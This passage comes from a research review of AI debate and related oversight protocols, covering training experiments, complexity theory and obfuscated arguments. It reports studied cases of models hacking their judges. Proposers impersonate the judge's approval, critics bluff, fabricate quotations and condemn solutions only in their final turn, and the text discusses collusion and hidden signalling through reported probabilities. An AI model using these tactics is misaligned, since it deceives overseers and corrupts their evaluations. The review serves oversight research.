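| Judge sees the answer only (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge sees the answer and a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the RLVR peak, since $(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6) \approx 0.45$. This estimate is rough because the RLVR peak comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than judge-only training, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

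The decline after the peak matters more in practice than the peak itself. The researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak, so comparing peaks makes judge-only training look better than it is. A developer without an answer key would see the reward still rising and keep training as the policy got worse. Under debate, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, so a developer who trained too long would lose little.

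Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. Sharing one set of weights may also let the two roles interfere with each other, but separate weights would double the memory needed.

The win rate between current versions of the players stays flat when both improve equally, so the researchers checked for progress by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training. The proposer improved for about the first 40%, and accuracy levelled off at the same point. The researchers saw no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies that beat each other in turn.

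### What the players learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fill its solutions with approving remarks that it attributed to the judge and to an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same training run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

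One problem concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and counted the $2^7 = 128$ sets of earlier letters that might remain. It then added made-up comments in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge could follow every step. The real judge accepted the answer. But letter 9 may also have been typed before lunch or arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ earlier letters remain, there are $k + 2$ possibilities instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

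With a critic, the impersonation disappeared, though the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some critiques gave the judge exactly what it needed. In one debate, the proposer had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound on their sum and assumed that the sum could equal this bound. The critic pointed out that the three numbers would then have to be the roots of a cubic equation that has only one real root, so no such numbers exist. The judge worked through the equation, agreed, and ruled against the answer.

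The critic also learned to nitpick, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it seldom did. Training led to the same behavior under two different prompts because the reward was the same. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, and the other asked for the strongest evidence against every solution.

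### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. In the judge-only runs, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed this, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a policy almost as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal did not improve the results with the normal judge.

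Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals had a negligible effect with untrained debaters, but left open whether they matter in training. The results here suggest that they do if the judge is weak enough and the critic has learned to exploit it. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. A proposer with a second turn could answer these claims, although its rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations. In its short evaluations, the judge still returned to the mathematical details.

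### Remedies without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of making the judge's task easier without training a second player, and neither gave the same protection. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, on the theory that an incorrect solution would be easier to spot beside a correct one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the original, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

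In preliminary runs, allowing draws in the debate or using a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than those of the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train together with the proposer.

They also tested whether the critic could do better. With the answering model fixed and the answer key available, they trained one critic to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They trained another to convince the judge of the correct verdict, which meant defending right answers as well as attacking wrong ones, but its reward rose only slowly. Knowing that an answer is wrong is evidently not enough to persuade this judge. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or its first impression may be too hard to change.

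### When the critic wins by bluffing

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which debate training made judge hacking worse. That experiment used harder questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In one format, the proposer answered and the critic replied. The other format also let the proposer rebut the critique, after which the critic spoke again.

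With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate answers than consultancy but less accurate ones than RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge was almost always right to begin with. The results come from one random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

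The judge's verdicts became less reliable as the answers improved. In the four-turn format with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics misled the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

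The researchers blame two features of the game: the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer is wrong, and it always speaks last. DeepMind's basic debate format has both features, yet its judge remained reliable. The most obvious difference is the length of the critiques. DeepMind's critic had 50 to 150 words, while the critic in the MATH experiment could write several hundred. In DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The two experiments also used different models, judges and problems, so length may not explain the whole difference in results. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen policy could already solve most of the MATH problems, and suspect this is why the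 researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

### Selecting critiques in place of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tried to predict the direction of training from sampled outputs. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, each problem took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every exchange, and the score was the probability it gave to a one-word verdict in the proposer's favor.

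To imitate a better-trained player, they used best-of-$n$ selection, which means drawing $n$ candidates from the pool and keeping the one with the best score for that player. If $N$ candidates are ranked from worst to best, the one at rank $k$ is selected with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With $N = 50$, the top candidate has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. The researchers first applied this method to the critiques of each solution, favoring those that lowered its score. They then applied it to the solutions, using their scores after criticism. Because $n$ can be set independently for critiques and solutions, they could strengthen the critic and the proposer separately, which is hard to do when both learn at once.

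The experiments used 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming tasks), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). On the programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect and also raised accuracy in the other two domains, but selecting the strongest of ten critiques added almost nothing. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean proofs. Debate also did worse on Lean than giving the proposer more tokens to think with, though it did better on the other tasks.

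Results on individual problems differed from the average. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming tasks, because it was better at working out a numerical counterexample. Selection lowered accuracy on a task where even the best critiques contained no valid counterexample.

One of the researchers' examples also shows how little the judge may check. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, and it used the formula $NM(NM + N - 1)$. A weak critique gave 6 steps for $N = 2$ and $M = 1$, which matched the formula, and the judge still rated the program more likely right than wrong. A strong critique gave 4 steps for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the program's score fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and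 an average of four more to reach the other. The case does refute the formula, but both critiques miscalculated it. A judge that repeated the calculation could have rejected the program after either critique.

According to a follow-up analysis posted under the Arcadia Alignment report, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques also improves accuracy considerably, because the score depends less on any single critique. Using the same samples to select the most damaging critique added little, except on programming tasks with rebuttals.

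These findings seem to conflict with DeepMind's conclusion that the critic must train alongside the proposer, but they come from best-of-$n$ selection, which works on each problem separately and only among texts that the model already writes. It can't develop a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues have evidence that such tricks carry over easily between problems. In their judge-based runs, higher reward on the training problems carried over to held-out problems better than it did under RLVR. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A proposer trained for long enough might therefore find a weakness that a fixed critic never exposes. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its selection may have been too weak to show the benefit of a trained critic, and DeepMind's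 runs with fixed critics were only preliminary, so neither result settles whether the critic must train too.

### Whether the critic has to be honest

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind don't require the critic to be honest. In a post about their experiment, they explain that they deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who must argue a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the method still works as intended when the critic lies, provided the proposer's answers become correct and aligned. The researchers who ran the MATH experiment accept that one could argue this, but they call judge hacking by the critic possibly their most important observation.

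A critic that fools the judge can still leave a useful training signal, because the update compares answers with each other. Suppose that, after the judge hears the critic, right answers get 30% of its votes on average and wrong answers get 10%. The judge rejects most right answers, but they still score 0.2 higher on average than wrong ones, so training favors them. Arcadia Alignment likewise says that the judge's score only has to be informative on average. This would explain how accuracy kept rising in the MATH experiment while the judge's verdicts got worse.

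In a more extreme test at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted its claims. The proposer still learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction to mislead is a mild test, since a model with a learned tendency to deceive might not give it up so easily.

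This tolerance has a limit. If the critic improves until right answers get 2% of the votes and wrong answers 1%, right answers still do better on average. But with eight independent votes, about 85% of right answers and 92% of wrong ones would receive no votes at all, so most comparisons would give the policy no training signal. DeepMind's runs without word limits seem to have passed this point, since the critic almost always won and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A dishonest critic is therefore harmless only while the judge still tells right answers from wrong ones often enough. Developers can't easily tell when the judge stops doing so on tasks with no answer key, which are the tasks where they most need debate.

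The argument from deployment also assumes that habits the model learns as critic stay in that role, which developers discard. In the DeepMind experiment, both roles use the same weights, so every reward for a successful bluff changes the model that will later be deployed. Kenton and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking in training partly because a model rewarded for getting around its user's intentions might learn to do so more generally. The same concern applies to a model rewarded for inventing quotations. Their experiment measured answer accuracy, and they leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

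The critic's honesty matters directly if developers run a full debate at deployment to catch bad behavior, because people or other systems would then act on what the critic writes. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a separate use with a further danger, since models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

### Repairs and their costs

Word limits are the only fix with training results. A 100-word limit forces the critic to choose its best point and leaves it less room to overwhelm the judge. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a short critique may be unable to explain a subtle flaw. This problem may not show up in competition mathematics, where a single wrong step often decides the answer and can be described in a sentence. It would be worse for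 a long research report, and worse still for an obfuscated argument, in which the critic can't identify the faulty step.

The researchers behind the MATH experiment suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Somebody has to decide whether the proposer has shown this, and in training that would be the judge whom the critic is already fooling. Suppose an objection raises the critic's reward by $g$ on average, and the judge calls it spurious with probability $q$, at a penalty of $\lambda$. The objection pays only if

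$$g > \lambda q$$

Suppose the critic is penalized 0.5 whenever the judge finds an objection spurious. A bluff that gains 0.4 and is exposed 10% of the time is worth making, because its expected penalty is only 0.05. A true but subtle objection might gain 0.1, and the judge might mistake it for a spurious one 40% of the time. Its expected penalty is then 0.2, so the critic does better to leave it out. With a weak judge, the penalty could therefore deter true objections without deterring bluffs that usually succeed. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious.

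Their other suggestion is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can reply to the other's last claim. The critic then loses the advantage of speaking last, but it still sees the answer before attacking it, which is part of the game's objective. It also doesn't stop a critic from praising the solution at first and saving its accusation for the end. Unless the judge disregarded new claims in final statements, the proposer would have to guess what to defend.

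The harm from giving up a last reply depends on how much replies contribute. Arnesen and colleagues, whose debaters already spoke simultaneously, found little sign that refutation affected the verdict, so the change would do almost no harm on their reading questions. With DeepMind's weakened judge, verdicts were more accurate when the proposer could answer the critique, and a simultaneous ending might lose some of that benefit. The researchers who propose these repairs don't yet know whether the changes would make the game robust or only allow subtler forms of judge hacking.

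## Long arguments whose error nobody can locate

In most of these experiments, a single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals helped mainly when the judge was weak. In theory, longer debates should help much more, because each added reply lets a weak judge settle a wider range of questions. But the theory assumes that the critic can always find the faulty step in a false argument.

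### What each further reply adds

A chess problem has the same logical form as a debate. The claim that White can force checkmate in two moves means that White has a first move such that, for every Black reply, White has a second move that gives checkmate. A spectator who knows only the rules may be unable to search every line of play, but can still check the claim by watching one game between perfect players. White will give checkmate on the second move if the claim is true, and Black will find a reply that prevents it if the claim is false.

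Irving and colleagues' formulas alternate in the same way between "there is" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$). Their judge $H$ runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Complexity theorists sort such problems into levels by the number of alternations, and these levels together form the polynomial hierarchy.

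| What the judge hears | Questions within reach | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $H(q)$ | P |
| An answer | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP, the first level |
| An answer and a critique | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | Second level |
| An answer, a critique and a rebuttal | $\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\,H(q,x,y,z)$ | Third level |
| Any polynomial number of replies | Alternations continue | PSPACE |

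Theorists believe, but have not proved, that each row contains problems that the row above it lacks. If they are right, a judge who hears one critique can settle questions that the judge could not settle from the answer alone, and hearing a rebuttal as well lets the judge settle more. The judge's job hardly changes from row to row, because it is always to check one short transcript.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

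Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the process with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes a single step, a call to a library function, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can now decide the debate by looking up a version number, without understanding the program.

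The same method works on any argument that the players can divide. If a proof has 1,000 steps, the proposer states what holds after step 500, and the critic chooses the half that contains the mistake. They then divide that half, and after ten rounds they reach a single step. This is called recursion, because each round applies the same procedure to a smaller piece of the argument. The method takes very little of the judge's time, but the critic must know in every round which half contains the mistake.

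### A thousand plausible steps

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people on physics questions and revised the rules whenever a dishonest debater discovered a trick. Some, for example, used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the flaw.

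Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has managed to find its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking a number $X$ and making two separate claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$ and that it has none above. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

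Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that searching for factors is far harder than checking a proof that the fast test works. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. A debater builds one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then arguing that it holds and that it implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of each argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to rule for the honest side.

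Some invented numbers show why long arguments are so hard to check. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true as far as anyone can tell. On average, one step is false. If the errors are independent, the whole argument is right with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A judge who checks 20 random steps will find a single error only 2% of the time. If all 20 steps are true, the probability that the argument is right rises from 36.8% to 37.5%.

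A critique doesn't help here, because an honest critic can say that the argument probably contains a false step, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument can win, and if the judge demands a specific error, obfuscated arguments always win. Recursive debate also fails, because a critic who has to guess the faulty half ten times in a row reaches the false step in only about one debate in 1,000. Scoring steps separately doesn't help either, because each step in a 1,000-step argument would get 0.999, and the product would be about 0.37 whether or not a step is false.

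Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. The argument may be short enough to search, or robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many steps are false. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false to overturn the conclusion, 20 random checks would expose a false conclusion 88% of the time. In their theoretical version of this limit, if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, debate reaches only MA instead of PSPACE. MA is a version of NP in which the judge may make random choices and occasional mistakes, so this puts debate roughly back in the second row of the table.

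### Writing out every step

One reply is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has the proposer write out the complete argument. The critic reads all of it and names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument is a legal contract, the human rater reads a few sentences, however long the contract is. An honest player needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

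An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because a person must be able to judge every step, and the protocol assumes that both models can accurately predict that person's judgement. The proposer must break down further any step that nobody can assess. An honest critic who has read the full argument therefore knows where the mistake is. But somebody must produce and read the full argument, which recursion was supposed to avoid. In the programming example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

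Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to questions on which people disagree. In their example, a model acting as the proposer reviews studies of caffeine and learning, excludes one because of a flaw in its methods, and predicts that 75% of human raters would see that flaw. If the critic disputes the prediction, raters give their opinion, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number $K$. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer may change by at most $K\delta$.

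The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. With $K = 1$, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, so a "constant" number of judgements isn't necessarily small. This figure doesn't estimate what a practical version would need, because the theorem is about how the number grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions rather than divided.

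### Betting against an estimate

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps recursion but no longer asks the critic to find the flaw. The critic becomes an estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true. The other player, the prover, has to show that these estimates are wrong. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
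2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability has moved in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference on average. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses the difference. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
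5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with the estimator's probability for it.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the new probability.

The prover also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. Later rounds carry more weight, so that the final human judgement counts most.

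Suppose exactly one step of the 1,000-step argument is false, and neither player knows which. The prover defends the argument by splitting it into ten parts of 100 steps, and the estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being sound. The prover picks one part and splits it into ten groups of ten steps, which the estimator gives 99% each, then splits one group into single steps, which get 99.9% each. If the prover bets that 99.9% is too low, the bet gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. The average gain is zero, so the estimator avoids losing to an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

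This is also a problem for an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps are true but the estimator claims that one is false and assigns the same probabilities, the prover wins the last bet every time but gains only 0.001. Training would have to detect this tiny difference in average reward to favor the sound argument over the obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee for honest provers to arguments that are stable. Take an argument whose subclaims have their correct truth values, and suppose that errors change each of them with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such pattern of errors,

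$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$. If exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, every subclaim has only a 10% chance of error but the conclusion always fails. A majority vote can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies must be wrong before the majority is lost, so $\rho = 4$ no matter how many studies there are. The definition dates from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

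If the argument has $d$ levels below the original question, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can limit the average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs toward rejection and rejects correct arguments that depend on every detail, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

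In the proof, the estimator repeatedly adjusts its probabilities until the prover can find no profitable bet. This takes more computation than the prover uses, and the amount grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the protocol is practical only if each claim has very few subclaims. But stability saves the most work in arguments like majority votes over many studies, which have many subclaims.

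### Sampling the evidence

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with simpler rules. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If it is, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favoring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

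In one example, the proposer says that two thirds of the published papers on a topic support a modeling assumption. If the majority doesn't support it, at least a quarter of the papers the proposer counted as supporting it don't. A critic who picks one of the counted papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim. If the proposer had claimed the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single false claim could reverse the majority. The critic could then object that the argument is too sensitive to one error and win without reading a paper.

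The critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the evidence, so it doesn't matter that nobody can locate the error. With $\rho$ measuring sensitivity as before, one run with $d$ levels catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch a false answer 95% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 papers, checking every claim at the lowest level would take $99^3$, or about 970,000, judgements.

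Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's and the result holds on average over many questions. In their method, honest play is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question. They expect this to make training more stable but haven't tested it.

Their second theorem shows that if human judgement is a black box, which the players can consult but not look inside, no protocol can reliably find the flaw with fewer than about $\rho^d$ queries. The 1,000-step argument, divided into tens at three levels, has $\rho^d = 10^3$, so finding its one false step takes on the order of 1,000 checks. To need fewer, the proposer would have to support the conclusion more redundantly. That may be possible for an empirical claim with many independent studies behind it, but a mathematical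 proof usually depends on every step. The players must also agree on the rule that connects the evidence to the conclusion, and a person must be able to verify that the rule is appropriate.

### Rewinding one model

The guarantees for debate assume that at least one of the two models argues for the correct answer. Developers can't easily assume this when they don't know whether they can trust either model. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the opponent and let the judge question a single model. Their protocols require much more work from the judge than debate does. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that work in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.

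Some methods rely on developers being able to save a model's state and restore it later. The model carries out a long computation that includes many human judgements or database lookups, and commits to an answer for each. The verifier asks about one of these answers, resets the model to the moment before the question, and asks about another. Because the model doesn't remember the earlier questions, it can't adapt its answers to them. The verifier checks a random sample of the answers and checks that the final result follows from them.

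This works for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers changes. A false result then requires more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers to be false. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, checking 59 random answers exposes a false result about 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on computations that get their answers from a classifier of handwritten digits. The largest made about 67 million ($2^{26}$) calls to the classifier, and the verifier typically repeated about 76 of them. The verifier was slower than running the computation itself when there were fewer than about seven million calls, but at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

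The guarantee now depends on other assumptions instead of the opponent's honesty. It fails if the model can write to storage that the verifier doesn't reset, which could easily happen with an agent that has access to files or the internet. The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation in advance, whereas debaters can divide up a question as they go. Removing the opponent doesn't solve the original problem either, because a computation that depends on all of its 1,000 steps isn't robust.

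### A first attempt at training

All these results describe what ideal players can achieve. In *When Debate Fails*, a Harvard University symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train real models in prover-estimator debate. Both players began as copies of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters; later runs used models with 3 or 8 billion. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and labeled the subclaims as true or false. The estimator learned from these labels, and the prover learned from debate outcomes through reinforcement learning.

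Neither player clearly improved. In the main run the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model its probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and the model changed little from its starting point. The prover often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The labels were also noisy. Guan and Hou list these as departures from the theory, which assumes calibrated estimates, stable decompositions, players who respond well to each other, and a reliable judge at the end.

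Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way gradient-based training works, and they call it structural. Their evidence doesn't establish this. A prover that barely changes during training provides little information about where the incentives would lead it, and the small models may have been unable to break down a reading question. Guan and Hou name model size and shallow debates as limitations, and they don't regard the result as a refutation of the protocol. Their experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. It does show that the theory's starting conditions are hard to meet, since a weak model may have to learn to write sensible subclaims before it can learn anything else from the reward. The successful training runs at DeepMind used a much more capable model and a simpler form of debate without decomposition.

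### What a sound protocol leaves open

Even if these difficulties were solved and every debate ended with the right verdict, debaters could still choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what emphasis, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater in the caffeine example might correctly argue that caffeine helps students, but always pick studies that make one brand of energy drink look good.

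Holland and colleagues analyze the freedom debaters have in reporting probabilities under the 2023 protocol, where the judge overrules a predicted probability only if it differs from the measured one by more than a set tolerance. With $K = 1$ the tolerance is 1/600, so a debater whose best estimate is 0.75 can report 0.751 or 0.749 with little risk, and can use the choice to convey information unrelated to the question. Each report contains very little of this information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose looking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which makes this strategy harder to use but doesn't rule out others.

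The calculation measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a human judge would notice it or change any belief because of it. As with a dishonest critic, the practical risk is greater if people act on what the debaters write than if developers use only the verdict as a training reward.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most of the theory is about a game with a known judge, while in training the model has to discover what the judge will accept. A winning strategy may exist without the model finding it. They also think the main advantage of AI systems over people is more likely to come from facts and patterns that the systems have learned and people haven't than from raw computing power, which is what the complexity analogy assumes.

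In their model of learning, a proposer answers a series of questions, debates each answer, and sees only the judge's verdicts. They construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn to answer, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Opponents who are rewarded for winning may have no reason to make the arguments that would teach them both the judge's standards. The finding doesn't show that opposition usually prevents learning, because the problems were specially constructed and DeepMind's policy did learn mathematics from an opponent that was trying to win.

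Wrong verdicts from a judge can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. There, the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, and $k$ wrong labels eventually add little more than $k$ mistakes. For debate, Lechner and colleagues prove that, for any whole number $m$ above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes $m$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of $m \times k$ mistakes if $k$ verdicts are wrong. With $m = 10$, for example, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to roughly 1,000 wrong answers.

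## Critiques of individual reasoning steps

Critics in debate usually attack a whole answer, and the judge decides how much each objection matters. A critic can instead go through a solution step by step, write down any errors, and give each step a verdict that becomes its reward. In the solution that ends in 83, such a critic would approve the first two steps and point out the double counting in the third. The rewards would be 1, 1 and 0, so training would discourage the faulty addition but not the two correct steps before it. The main difficulty is getting verdicts that are right often enough to train on.

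### Answers or steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained two copies of a language model on grade-school word problems. The first learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, and the second learned by reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer. They got the answer wrong almost equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the first copy's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's, although raters disagreed so often that these figures are rough. One solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that their owner "goes out 6 face masks every day". The researchers concluded that checking answers is enough when only the answer matters. It is also much cheaper, since each label is a few characters long instead of a full solution.

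Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model using only final answers, labeling every step of a solution "correct" if the final answer was right. The model's predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the kind of labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It had learned to check steps without human labels for them, probably because recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Using this model instead of the answer key in training reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step there rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

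A year later, Lightman and colleagues argued for feedback on steps. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. For most solutions, the labelers stopped at the first mistake. The researchers used reward models to pick one solution from as many as 1,860 per problem, but did not train the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems. It did better than a majority vote and a reward model trained on answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

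The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, with identical solutions and a large reward model in place of the human labelers. Training on step labels still gave better results. The smaller experiment also suggests why Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage in final answers. A small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels do better only as their number grows. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that another attempt failed provides little information. Learning where the first mistake occurred also shows that the steps before it were sound.

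### Where one step ends

These reward models rated steps without giving reasons. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a critique of each step before judging it.

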